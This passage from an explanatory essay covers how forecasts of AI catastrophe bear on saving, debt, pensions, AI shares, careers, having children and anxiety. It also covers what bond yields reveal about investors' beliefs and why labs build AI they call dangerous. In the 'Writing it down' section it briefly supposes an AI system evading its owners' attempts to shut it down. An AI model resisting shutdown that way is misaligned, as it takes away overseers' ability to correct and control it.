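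High returns strengthen the case for saving. If each pound saved became three pounds in the job-loss future, the worker in the table should save 36 instead of 33. Investors would get such returns only if they owned the right assets. Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which AI that can do most human work raises economic growth from 2% to 11% a year. The interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero, while the extra return investors expect from shares rises from 6% to over 20%, so someone with all her savings in the bank would miss most of the gain.

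An earlier model shows how the fear of being left behind could change everyone's saving at once. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that when transformative AI arrives, it replaces all human workers, and households receive the income from its labour according to their wealth. In the main version, a household that is 10% richer on that day gets 10% more of this income. Households therefore have reason to save both for the ordinary return on their investments and for a bigger claim on the income that used to be wages.

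But every family saves more for the same reason, so none gains on the others and all have given up spending for nothing. Interest rates rise because only owning capital counts towards a family's share. A family that lends its money gives up part of that share, so it wants a high rate in return.

Maresca ran the model with two sets of beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive, one based on forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other on the forecasting site Metaculus. With competition for AI wealth, the one-year interest rate starts at 9.85% under Cotra's dates and 16.34% under Metaculus's. Without competition, it is about 3% in both cases. If the AI wealth is divided much more in favour of the rich, the rate rises by only one or two more percentage points.

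Households in this model start by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca calls extreme. He assumes that all families are equally rich, hold the same beliefs and foresee the consequences, and he leaves out extinction. Without the competition, households spend more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be richer later. Interest rates also rise in one of his two models and fall in the other. Both models are useful for showing how a belief about AI could affect saving, but neither is a sound basis for choosing a mortgage.

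### Debts and locked pensions

In the equation, the annual hazard adds directly to the highest interest rate worth paying. If the woman would normally borrow at up to 3%, a forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years raises that limit to about 4%, and a forecast of 50% raises it to about 10%. The 10% forecast therefore doesn't justify a personal loan at 8%, let alone borrowing as much as possible in the expectation of never paying it back.

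Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, advises against large debts other than a mortgage, even for people much more pessimistic than that. He asks what a borrower will do if the money is due in 2033 and the world hasn't ended. If she means to repay it, she has to start preparing now, so the loan lets her spend very little more. He applies this even to someone who shares Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that superhuman AI seems inevitable by 2050 and would almost certainly kill everyone, because that person could still easily be alive when the debt came due. Mowshowitz would also make an exception for someone with a very good use for the money, such as making the catastrophe less likely, since that spending may come too late if she waits.

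He also doubts that spending freely would make her happy. It can be fun for a day or a month, he writes, but after that it feels empty, and being unprepared for an ordinary future is stressful. He recommends doing the most important items on a bucket list sooner. The logarithmic model leaves out this emptiness and stress, so it may overstate what a pessimist gains by spending early.

A mortgage is different because it is a cheap, long loan for something she can live in. With a rate fixed for the whole term, she also gains if interest rates rise. Suppose she borrows $300,000 over 30 years at 6% and market rates then jump to 12%. Her remaining payments would be worth only about $175,000 to a lender, so she would in effect have gained $125,000. To keep that gain, she would have to go on paying about $1,800 a month, which would be difficult if AI had taken her job. High rates could also reduce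 the price of the house, and if rates instead fell to near zero, she would gain nothing from having fixed hers. Mowshowitz warns that a house ties up money and ties the owner to one place, and suggests that buyers ask how hard it would be to undo the decision.

An American can usually empty a workplace pension early by paying income tax and a 10% penalty, and Mowshowitz puts the delay at about a week. He says it doesn't take very many years for the tax advantages to outweigh the penalty, but the time depends on how the savings would otherwise be taxed. Consider a saver who earns 7% a year and pays 25% income tax, both when she earns the money and when she withdraws it. The pension comes out ahead after about nine years, even with the penalty, if she would otherwise pay that tax on her returns every year. It takes more than 30 years if she would otherwise pay only 15% on her gains when she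 sells.

The woman with the pension doesn't have that choice, because her money is locked up until 2058. If she lost her job in 2032, she couldn't touch any of it. The risk of job loss is a reason for her to save more, but to put some of the extra where she can reach it, even if that means giving up some tax relief. Mowshowitz prefers to talk about building up assets rather than saving for retirement, because money can be useful in a crisis long before retirement.

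### Shares in AI companies

Someone who fears losing her job to AI can buy shares in the companies that would profit from replacing her. If those companies succeed, the shares should make up for some of her lost wages. If AI kills everyone, everything she owns will be worthless whether or not she bought the shares.

How well AI shares work as a hedge depends on their price. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden leap in AI that raises total spending in the economy by 50% but cuts the typical household's spending by 25%. The dividends of AI companies rise to 3.2 times their old level, and those of other companies to 1.2 times. If investors give the leap a 1% chance each year, they pay roughly twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. $100 of AI shares therefore pays about half as much in dividends as $100 of other shares before the leap,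 and only about a third more after it.

The household in Chen's model can't buy the most valuable shares, which belong to founders and early investors, so it can only partly insure itself. A higher risk of extinction makes this insurance worth less, since it pays out only if people survive. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write nearly all of the paper, and says in his preface that one of its formal results is wrong as stated. The dividend figures follow directly from numbers he chose, so they illustrate the idea rather than predict returns.

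Picking the winning companies is also hard. Chow and colleagues point out that the company that builds transformative AI may not be listed on any stock exchange, and that a government might seize its profits. They compare the choice to investing in car makers at the start of the twentieth century. A broad index fund holds shares in hundreds of companies, including the large listed AI companies, so an investor doesn't have to bet on one firm.

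People who think AI is dangerous also disagree about whether it is right to own such shares. Mowshowitz argues that investing gives AI companies more money and ambition, and so speeds up what the investor fears. He exempts Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft because he thinks they have so much cash that their share price hardly affects what they can spend on AI. Gleave, by contrast, is willing to own shares in AI companies' suppliers.

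A small investor who buys shares on a stock exchange can argue that this does little to help the company, because the money usually goes to the previous owner and the purchase barely moves the price. This argument is weaker when a private laboratory is raising new funds, because the laboratory receives the money directly. It is also weaker for a large group of investors, because their combined purchases raise the share price, which makes it easier for the company to attract staff by paying them in shares.

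Some worried people go further and want to own AI shares to do good with them, since the shares would be worth most when AI was advancing fastest and safety work was most urgent. Mowshowitz said he had not set up a fund for this purpose because he didn't think it would do more good than harm. A smaller objection is that shareholders may find it harder to support a law that slows AI down if it would also cut their pensions. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, which at least removed that conflict.

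### Advice that survives a change of forecast

Some decisions are the same whether someone puts the risk over the next ten years at 1% or 50%. The clearest example is keeping an emergency fund. She might need the money within two years, and the chance that the world lasts that long is 98% under the 10% forecast and 87% under the 50% forecast. The possibility of losing her job to AI makes the fund more valuable under either forecast.

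At every credence in that range, it also makes sense to avoid debts she could repay only if AI made her rich, and not to put all her savings into a few AI companies. If her employer matches her pension contributions pound for pound, she doubles her money at once. Ignoring tax and investment returns, she should take the offer if the money has more than a 50% chance of being useful when she can draw it. Most people's forecasts meet that condition, but not those of someone who gives extinction 50% and abundance another 20%.

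None of this is personal financial advice, which would have to account for a person's tax, debts, health, family and country. Age alone can reverse the answer to whether someone should save less. A 35-year-old who sees a 50% chance of extinction within ten years has good reason to put less into a pension she can't draw on until 2058. A 63-year-old with the same forecast who retires in two years will probably need nearly all of her pension.

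## How should work, study and children be planned, and how can one live with the worry?

How far the forecast should influence a decision depends mainly on how long the decision takes to bring benefits and how hard it is to reverse. If the woman with the pension changes her mind about AI, she can change how much she saves next month, but it would be harder to reverse a decision to take a degree, quit a job or have a child.

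| Decision | Time before it pays off | Cost of reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Evening course in a useful skill | Months | A few hundred pounds |
| Six years of professional training | Six years or more | Grows every year |
| Leaving a secure job to look for work on AI risk | Months or years | High in mid-career, low at 22 |
| Having a child | Starts at once, continues for decades | Nobody can reverse it |

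The risk of an upheaval most reduces the value of decisions whose benefits come late. If a decision would be hard to reverse, she has reason to test the idea on a small scale first, whatever she expects from AI. An evening course brings benefits so soon, and is so easy to drop, that she can ignore the forecast when she chooses one. Waiting can also be irreversible. If she waits from 35 until 40, she can still start a course, but she may no longer be able to have a child.

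### Six years of training

Suppose her 19-year-old nephew is considering a profession that takes six years to enter, and AI has a 10% chance of transforming it each year. He would have a 53% chance (0.9 to the sixth power) of qualifying before that happens. Extinction is a much smaller threat to his studies, since a 10% chance of it within ten years would leave him a 94% chance of finishing.

Whether he should start training depends on how long he could expect to work afterwards and what he would do instead, as well as on the 47% chance of upheaval before he qualifies. If he works for 35 years after qualifying, he can expect an average of 4.7 years in the profession as it is now. A friend who takes a one-year course for a trade with the same yearly risk, and then works for 40 years, can expect 8.0. If the upheaval made both qualifications worthless, his profession would have to pay 71% more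 a year than hers to make up for the longer training (ignoring fees and interest). Without the risk from AI, it would have to pay only 14% more.

However, a transformed profession may still pay. If both of them could still earn half as much afterwards, he would need only 21% more. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gave radiology as a hopeful example in a podcast interview with Qureshi (2026). People have long predicted that AI would put radiologists out of work because it is good at reading images, yet employment is up and average American pay is around $500,000. He attributes this to radiologists spending only about a third of their time analysing images, so AI makes them perhaps 20% or 30% more productive and hospitals may want more of them. The example is reassuring only while AI does part of the job, because a system that could also talk to patients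 and decide when to trust a scan would leave little reason to hire a radiologist.

Todd doubts that a student who could become a consultant should train as a plumber to escape AI, because office pay could fall and plumbers' pay could rise for a long time before the two were equal. But he thinks AI strengthens the case for a trade for someone who was already undecided.

Advice about particular skills goes out of date quickly. Mowshowitz, who thinks all the earlier predictions about which jobs would disappear now look wrong, recommended learning to code over learning other things. But by May 2026 Todd was describing AI as very good at software tasks that take several hours. The nephew would do better to choose a course that leads to several kinds of work and awards a usable qualification halfway. He can also reconsider every year, so if an upheaval came in his second year, he would lose two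 years of study rather than six.

### Moving into work on AI risk

The forecast can also be a reason to change jobs, because some jobs might reduce the risk. 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. It admitted that this was a bet that might fail.

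80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* argues that one more person working full-time on AI risks could make an unusually large difference, because only a few thousand people do so now, compared with millions working on conventional social problems. The field needs managers, writers and policy specialists as well as engineers. Someone who is undecided could try the work for five years and probably return to their old career afterwards.

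The value of further training depends on how long there will be to use it. 80,000 Hours expects the period of useful work to last between 4 and 15 years, because important work would continue after AGI arrived, and suggests that a year spent becoming 30% more productive is probably worthwhile. Over ten years, one year of training and nine of more productive work produce as much as 11.7 years of work without the training. Over four years, they produce as much as 3.9, slightly less than working the full four years untrained. The training increases total output if the whole period lasts longer than about four years and four months.

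The case for moving into AI safety work is strongest when a person is unusually good at it, has enough savings to survive failure, and would fill a post that would otherwise stay empty. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models these conditions for an imaginary software engineer in her thirties who takes six months off to apply for jobs. The same reasoning works for the woman with the pension. Suppose, to use invented figures, that six months off would cost her £30,000 in lost pay and donations, and that she values the good she would do in the new job at £300,000 over ten years. She breaks even if she has a 10% chance of getting the job.

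But if she didn't take the job, the employer would hire someone else. If the next-best applicant would do 80% as much good as she would, her own contribution is worth £60,000, and her break-even chance rises to 50%.

Applying for more jobs helps less than it seems to, because employers in the same field look for similar things. If ten applications each had an independent 5% chance of success, she would have a 40% chance of at least one offer. But if there were a 50% chance that she suited the work, with each application then having a 10% chance of success, and otherwise no chance of an offer, her overall chance would be only 33%, even though each application would still have a 5% chance on average.

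Competition for AI safety jobs is severe. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes a full-time move into the field that began in March 2025. After about seven months spent mainly applying for jobs and fellowships, its writer decided that newcomers had almost no chance of getting entry-level posts, and now advises them to start their own projects if they have a financial safety net. In a forum discussion titled *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a commenter complained in February 2026 that the world seems to need everyone to work on AI but lacks jobs for half the good people who want to.

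The call for more people could still be right. If a few exceptional recruits do far more good than everyone else, the field gains from attracting many applicants to find them, even though most fail. If good applicants differ little, each extra one mostly means another person taking a sabbatical that leads nowhere. According to the post on career changes, nobody has the data to tell which is true. In one version of its model, the field would benefit most from about 11,600 applicants, but individuals would have reason to keep joining until there were more than 178,000. These totals depend on assumed figures, but they show how advice could suit each person who follows it and still waste much effort overall.

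Well-meant work can also do harm. Mowshowitz warns that people who go into AI to help usually end up working mainly on making it more capable. 80,000 Hours says it is extremely hard to know whether one is making things better or worse, and leaves open whether worried people should join the leading AI companies. A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* asked why the organization still advertised jobs in AGI development. Before accepting a job, the woman could ask what her employer would lose by leaving it unfilled. If the only effect would be to delay the launch of a new model by a few weeks, her concern about safety doesn't make the job safety work.

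Her friends may also sway her estimate of the risk. Mowshowitz recalls an earlier scare in which people made drastic decisions based on beliefs that he thinks spread through a social circle with little physical evidence. Moving into AI safety could expose her to the same pressure, since her salary, status and friendships might come to depend on her having a high p(doom). At an AI company, the pressure could lower her estimate instead. If she writes down her estimate and reasons before she moves, she can later check whether new evidence or new colleagues changed her mind.

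80,000 Hours also warns that the work can be overwhelming because it means facing the possible end of humanity every day, and Mowshowitz adds that exhausted people help nobody. She can learn a lot about her fit before she takes any of these risks. 80,000 Hours suggests spending 20 to 200 hours reading and talking to people in the field. *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* recommends asking a possible employer what would make her the best candidate in three months' time. She could also apply for a few jobs before resigning, and for a grant to cover the change. If a major funder turned her down, the post on career changes would advise her to keep her job. She could still give the £30,000 to an organisation that does the work.

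### Whether to have children

Mowshowitz thinks people should still have children. He would rather exist for a while than never exist, and he thinks children make the world better even if it then ends. He also thinks they give their parents hope and a reason to make an effort. He would consider different advice only for the very few people uniquely placed to reduce the danger.

The benefits to parents can't justify exposing a child to the risk, so the case for having one depends on whether the child's own life would be worth living. A happy life that ended at ten probably would be, because a child can enjoy being three without ever reaching adulthood.

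A child's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe varies greatly between forecasts. If the woman's 5% by 2058 is the chance that everyone dies, and the risk is spread evenly over those years, a baby born now has a 2.8% chance of dying in the catastrophe before turning 18. If the risk is instead 10% over the next ten years, the baby's chance is 10% if the danger then ends, and 17% if it continues at the same rate. One father, who lectures on global catastrophes, takes comfort in knowing that his son faced worse odds in neonatal intensive care.

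Someone can agree that a short life may be good and still not want to start one under these conditions. If the woman never has a child, no child suffers or misses anything, whereas a child who dies at nine loses a future she had begun to look forward to and may be frightened first. Mowshowitz's argument that a short, happy life has value is weakest for outcomes that people survive, because loss of control might leave a child alive for decades in a terrible world.

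People with similar forecasts have decided differently about having children. David Krueger, who puts the chance of extinction above 50%, chose not to have any. The blogger who wrote *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* thinks survival would take luck that humanity hasn't earned, and has a baby daughter who may not reach adolescence. The blogger's wife wrote to the baby that they could at least give her "a house filled with love".

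The 2.8% forecast should rarely outweigh a strong wish to have a child or not to have one. It is also not a good reason for a 35-year-old woman to wait five years for more information about AI, because she might lose the chance to have a child and still be just as uncertain. Mowshowitz won't hide the risk from his own children, but he sees no use in telling a child that she may not grow up.

Good data on whether fear of AI changes plans for children or study are hard to find. The nearest evidence on study is the finding about carriers of the Huntington's gene, who face a personal and far more certain danger. In *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review of the research, the psychiatrist Jo (2026) notes that people who fear they can't keep up with AI may lose interest in learning. Most of the studies Jo reviewed questioned participants only once, so they can't show whether anxiety caused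 the participants' other problems.

### What the evidence on distress measures

The most alarming figure is very weak evidence about fear of AI. In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) found a fear of death linked to AI in 96% of 300 volunteers in Saudi Arabia, recruited through social media. They used a general questionnaire about existential anxiety and added a phrase about recent AI development to the start of each statement, so someone who often worries about death could easily agree without thinking of AI. Almost half of the participants didn't know about recent developments such as ChatGPT. The results also contain mistakes, since one table lists 211 single participants and another lists 211 married ones.

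*Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* used a much better sample, 3,270 adults selected to match the German population by sex, age and region. In January 2025 they scored an average of 69.6 on a scale from 21 to 147, below the midpoint of 84. But the scale covers learning to use AI, losing work to it, depending on it and finding humanlike machines disturbing, so someone terrified of extinction but secure at work could get a low score.

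American surveys suggest that concern is growing, especially among the young. CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports that 55% of people aged 18 to 29 are more concerned than excited about AI, up from 29% in 2022, though many of them presumably hold that opinion without feeling anxious. KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) reports that one in four Americans feels anxious about AI, but the figure comes from Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy.

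Therapists hear about AI more often than they used to, though much of the distress concerns work. A New York psychologist quoted in Mediafax's Romanian report *Munca în era AI* most often hears people say they are afraid of becoming useless. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that when the therapist Rachel Wood informally asked therapists at one Oregon workshop whether clients raised existential fears about AI, about half said yes. It also describes Emma Basto, a mother of three with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who thought about AI almost constantly for several days after reading the latest predictions of doom. She felt that continuing to think about it would somehow keep her safe.

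Jo treats AI anxiety as a stress response that can worsen existing problems, not as a diagnosis. Fear of catastrophe is one of the five kinds she describes. Few studies have tested treatments for AI anxiety, so her recommendations rely mainly on what helps with other kinds of anxiety.

Some of those treatments are poorly suited to the fear of extinction. Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches patients to notice when they overestimate a danger. A therapist could reasonably challenge a patient who felt certain of dying within a year, but not one who put the chance of extinction at 10%, as the median AI researcher does. Jo also suggests that anxious people gradually start using AI tools, for example to summarise documents. This may help someone who fears being left behind at work, but an AI tool's ability to summarise a document well isn't evidence that people will keep control of much more powerful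 systems.

Acceptance and commitment therapy seems more suitable because it doesn't require the patient and therapist to agree on the odds of catastrophe. The patient learns to notice a frightening thought without obeying or fighting it, and to keep doing what she values. The blogger with the baby daughter uses a version of this approach and finds that not fighting the dread makes it fade into the background sooner. The blogger also warns that depression makes every prediction gloomier and that certainty of doom can feel easier to bear than uncertainty, so a person in despair has reason to distrust a sudden rise in her estimate of the risk.

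Doing something about the danger may also ease the worry. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, quoted in The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, compares the mood to depression over climate change, in which people sense that something is deeply wrong but feel that action is futile. Todd told Qureshi that he feels less stressed when he is doing his part. His whole career is giving this kind of advice, so his experience may not be typical. Anyone whose worry disrupts sleep, work or relationships for weeks, or leads to thoughts of suicide, needs professional help, whatever the true probability of a catastrophe.

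### Does a normal life excuse neglect?

Mowshowitz sums up his advice as "Normal Life is Worth Living", and he means it even for people who think catastrophe is very likely and fairly near. An ordinary future might still arrive, and their loved ones need them to be ready for it. Someone who neglects her health, friends and work will suffer for it within a few years, sooner than most forecasts expect a catastrophe. If she has arranged her whole life around catastrophe, she will find it hard to admit a mistake. Staying healthy and solvent also lets her help when she gets the chance.

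A critic could object that all this would also suit someone who thought the forecast was nonsense. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* asks whether a person who believes in doom but never thinks about it is any better off than one who doesn't believe in it. On this view, humanity is in danger because too many people believe whatever is pleasant and convenient, and deliberate distraction has much the same effect.

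Mowshowitz says people need far less certainty about the danger to speak out or work on the problem than to gamble their finances on it. But "stay healthy in case you can help later" is an easy excuse for doing nothing, because "later" has no date. Someone could follow that advice for 30 years, agree throughout that AI was dangerous, and never write to a politician. Writing a letter, donating and voting all fit into a normal life, so wanting one is no reason to skip them.

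Thinking about the danger all day wouldn't correct the neglect either. Another parent who takes the forecast seriously fears breaking down after staring too hard at the possibility that a young son won't grow up. This parent believes people have a duty to improve the world, not to feel its sadness, and points out that instruments can measure the sun's brightness without anyone staring at it.

### Writing it down

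The woman with the pension can make such a tool in an evening. She writes down her estimate, such as "a 5% chance of loss of control by 2058". Then she lists the decisions that a different estimate might change, what she will do for now, and what would make her reconsider.

| Decision | Plan at 5% | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Pension | Keep paying in | A credence above 30%, or a serious threat to her job |
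| Work | Read for 50 hours, then apply for three posts by June without resigning | An offer, or three rejections |
| Child | Decide on other grounds | A credence above a limit that she and her partner set now |
| Politics | Write to her MP about the current AI safety bill | A new bill or an election |

She also decides in advance what evidence would raise or lower the 5%. She might raise it if an AI system, outside a test, spent more than a week evading its owners' attempts to shut it down. She might lower it if independent testers found, several years in a row, that the most capable systems accepted correction even when they could have avoided it. Another frightening interview shouldn't change it unless it contains new facts, because she already expects more such interviews.

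She should state the conditions clearly enough for a friend to judge whether events have met them. She will find it harder to move a limit once she reaches it if the friend keeps a copy. A yearly review would catch slow changes that no single event reveals, and her nephew could do his own review before he pays each year's fees.

Between reviews, she should stop deliberating. In The Straits Times' *Your chatbot isn’t a therapist*, clinicians describe people who repeatedly ask a chatbot the same worried question. Each answer calms them briefly and strengthens the urge to ask again. Jo advises anxious patients to choose a few reliable sources, limit their time on them, and avoid searching before bed. The list could become one more thing to check, so someone prone to obsessive worry should open it only on the dates she has set, or when something on it has plainly happened.

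## How do markets, companies and governments treat a risk they half believe in?

The woman with the pension can settle on a 5% chance of catastrophe and work out what follows. Markets, companies and governments are made up of many people with different estimates, so they have no single probability to act on. A minister who fears losing control of AI may need money from a colleague who thinks the idea is absurd. But investors still have to price 30-year loans, companies have to decide what to launch, and governments have to decide what to allow.

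### Interest rates as a forecast

People who lend a government money for 30 years presumably expect someone to be alive to collect the repayment. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that interest rates on such loans therefore reflect lenders' expectations about transformative AI, and that lenders were sceptical about it.

A household that expects a catastrophe saves less, as the household saving equation showed. If every household does so, borrowers compete for a smaller pool of savings and interest rates rise. For a whole economy, the rule is:

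r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the interest rate after inflation (the real rate), ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including for their chance of dying, and g is the expected growth of spending. θ measures how much people dislike uneven spending over time, and is the inverse of σ in the household's equation. A higher risk of extinction raises ρ, and explosive growth raises g. In both cases people have little reason to save, because they may die soon or expect to be rich soon. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%.

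In the data Chow and his co-authors collected, real rates had never gone above 5%. The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4% a year. A buyer who holds it to maturity will get back about 30% of the purchasing power they lent. It would be strange for anyone who expected either extinction or universal wealth before 2071 to buy it.

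They also calculated how much various forecasts should raise the American 30-year real interest rate, assuming that transformative AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone and otherwise brings 30% annual growth.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

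The 15% hardly changes the predicted interest rate. In the 45% case, the rate is 5.8% if the AI is certain to be safe and 6.3% if it is certain to kill everyone. Interest rates might therefore show whether investors expect AI to transform the world, but they are a very poor guide to whether investors expect to survive it.

Interest rates can't show much about a modest risk either. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years adds only about one percentage point to the rate on a ten-year loan, and the woman's 5% by 2058, if it meant extinction, would add 0.16 points. Ordinary economic news moves rates by more than that. By 31 March 2026 the American 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, its highest in at least 20 years, according to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin attributes most of the rise to monetary policy and the fight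 against inflation, and thinks heavy borrowing by technology companies has probably contributed. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, also reports that data-centre investment is pushing rates up. The increase since 2022 is close to what a sudden belief in a 10% risk per decade would cause, but nobody can separate the effect of such a belief from the other causes. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors don't share Nate Soares's forecast of a better-than-even chance of extinction within ten years, but hardly evidence that they reject a 5% risk.

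### Could the bond market be missing it?

Some economists doubt that transformative AI would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* presents Nicholas Decker's argument that growth can mean better goods as well as more of them. If £10,000 will buy a cure in 2040 for a disease that is incurable today, a pound will be worth more then, and people should save for it. Interest rates would then fall as the cure came closer.

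The effect on interest rates also depends on who gets rich. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy people have the most influence on asset prices, so rates would rise even if only a small elite expected a fortune. But in Maresca's model, from *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, the people who get rich buy shares, so people who have gained little and worry about their wages set the price of safe bonds. Yields in the model fall slightly for loans of every length, even when AI spreads very fast.

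Another objection is that traders may never have considered the question. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post *AGI and the EMH* recalled that share prices took weeks to fall in early 2020, after attentive people could already see a pandemic coming. Chow and his co-authors offer examples of traders working out more than the public had been told. After the first public announcement of hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, although nobody had announced that the bombs used lithium. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, traders seem to have identified the responsible contractor before any official did. In both cases, however, traders were reacting to an event that had already happened.

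If investors are wrong, someone ought to be able to profit. Chow and colleagues estimate that a three-percentage-point rise in interest rates would cut the value of long-dated American government debt by about $1 trillion, and anyone who had bet against that debt would gain. They mention that the safety researcher Paul Christiano has written publicly about making such a bet. As with other bets on catastrophe, a fund manager who bets too early may lose her clients, and she will never collect if the catastrophe arrives overnight. The three economists accept the second problem, but they think the bet is pointless only if the catastrophe is very sudden and the market very slow to react.

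A successful bet wouldn't prove much either, because an investor could make money without being right about AI. An investor who had bet against a fund of 20-year inflation-linked bonds at the end of 2022 might have gained around 23% by March 2026, before costs, if the fund's yields had risen as much as the 30-year rate.

### What happened to bonds when new models came out

The level of interest rates has too many causes to isolate a belief about AI, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at changes around particular dates. Their revised version of July 2026 covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They tracked the yields on American government bonds before and after each date. (A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price, so it falls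 when the price rises.)

Bond yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds. The drop lasted about six weeks and usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

Since 30 dates are few and other news moves bonds every day, the two economists checked whether chance could explain the fall. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones, and counted how often these produced a change as large. They also kept the real dates and shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. Then they split the releases by how Metaculus forecasters changed their median date for general AI, which moved earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of the other 13. Finally, they tested whether yields fell most when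 the forecast date moved earlier by the most.

The table gives p-values, corrected for the number of bonds tested. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the releases had no connection with yields.

| Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| Random dates, all releases | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| Shifted yields, all releases | 0.080 | 0.150 |
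| Random dates, 17 "faster" releases | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Shifted yields, 17 "faster" releases | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Size of yield change against size of forecast change | 0.003 | 0.441 |

Yields showed no significant change around the 13 disappointing releases. The result for the 17 encouraging ones keeps its direction when any one, two or three dates are dropped. It also holds at long maturities when the random comparison dates are drawn only from days that usually move bonds, such as Federal Reserve meetings. But it is much weaker over the longer window, and more than half of the releases fall in 2025, when their windows overlap heavily. This is respectable evidence, though from a small sample, that bond yields move around AI releases.

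The meaning of the fall in yields is less clear. In the simple theory, news of faster AI progress should raise rates, because it makes both extinction and explosive growth more likely. In their September 2025 version, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, Andrews and Farboodi took the fall to mean that investors expected slower growth in consumption, or thought extinction and limitless abundance less likely. The 2026 version keeps this calculation but treats it as only one reading. If growth expectations stayed the same, that reading implies that each release cut investors' estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points over all 30 releases. Probabilities can't fall below zero, so investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 2.93% a year, or about 26% over a decade. Chow and colleagues had found no sign of anything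 like that in the level of rates.

The 2026 version therefore sets out other explanations, including Maresca's. The economist Ricardo Caballero suggests that an AI boom enriches people who save most of what they gain, and that some of this money goes into safe bonds. Howard Kung and his co-authors suggest that faster growth would improve the American government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, the cost of insuring against an American default should probably have changed too, but it barely did. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but that their data can't show what kind of transformation investors expect.

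Even the direction in which yields move depends on which models are counted. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 models, 23 of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download, modify and run them. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. When the two groups were pooled, these changes almost cancelled out.

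Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors may be reacting to who will profit from AI, or to how many firms will need to borrow to use it. Björkegren warns that the rise around open releases is sometimes hard to distinguish from the general trend. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward and releases that pushed them back, whereas Andrews and Farboodi's strongest results depend on that split. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, their pattern was weaker but still present. Until somebody explains the disagreement, it would be rash to treat a fall in yields as a sign of either comfort or alarm about AI.

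### A future in which nobody is paid

A fall in a bond's price can't show whether investors think human extinction or material abundance has become more likely. Suppose a bond will pay £100 in ten years, and investors come to see a 10% chance that everyone will be dead by then. They will pay 10% less for it, because the £100 is worth nothing to them if they are dead. They will also pay 10% less if they instead see a 10% chance that machines will by then provide everything free.

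Comparing bonds doesn't get around this. Suppose an ordinary bond costs £60 and an inflation-linked bond that pays out on the same day costs £75. A new 10% risk of extinction cuts them to £54 and £67.50, so the first still costs 80% as much as the second. Andrews and Farboodi found that this ratio did change around AI releases, at longer maturities, so a shift in the odds of extinction or abundance can't be the whole explanation for the fall in yields. But the ratio doesn't measure those odds. Share prices don't either, since a chip maker's high share price reflects only the futures in which its owners are alive to receive dividends.

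### Building what one calls dangerous

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies have since built far more capable systems. The usual defence is that somebody will build them anyway, so the world is safer if careful people are in the lead.

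A careful company can have a sound argument for building AI that it thinks could cause a catastrophe, but the argument depends on two effects that nobody has measured. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the company stays out and 9% if it takes part, because it shares its safety research and sets an example. Then it should take part. But if its presence also makes its rivals hurry, and that adds two percentage points, the risk becomes 11% and it should stay out.

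Critics point out that each new company founded out of caution has become another competitor. A group that included Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI partly because they feared Google's lead, and people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic partly because they worried about safety there. Every laboratory can also believe it is more careful than the others, and they can't all be right. Even if each of six companies is correct that dropping out alone would achieve nothing, the risk might fall to 1% if all six stopped together. So the argument can justify staying in the race only if the company also works seriously to get a rule that binds everyone.

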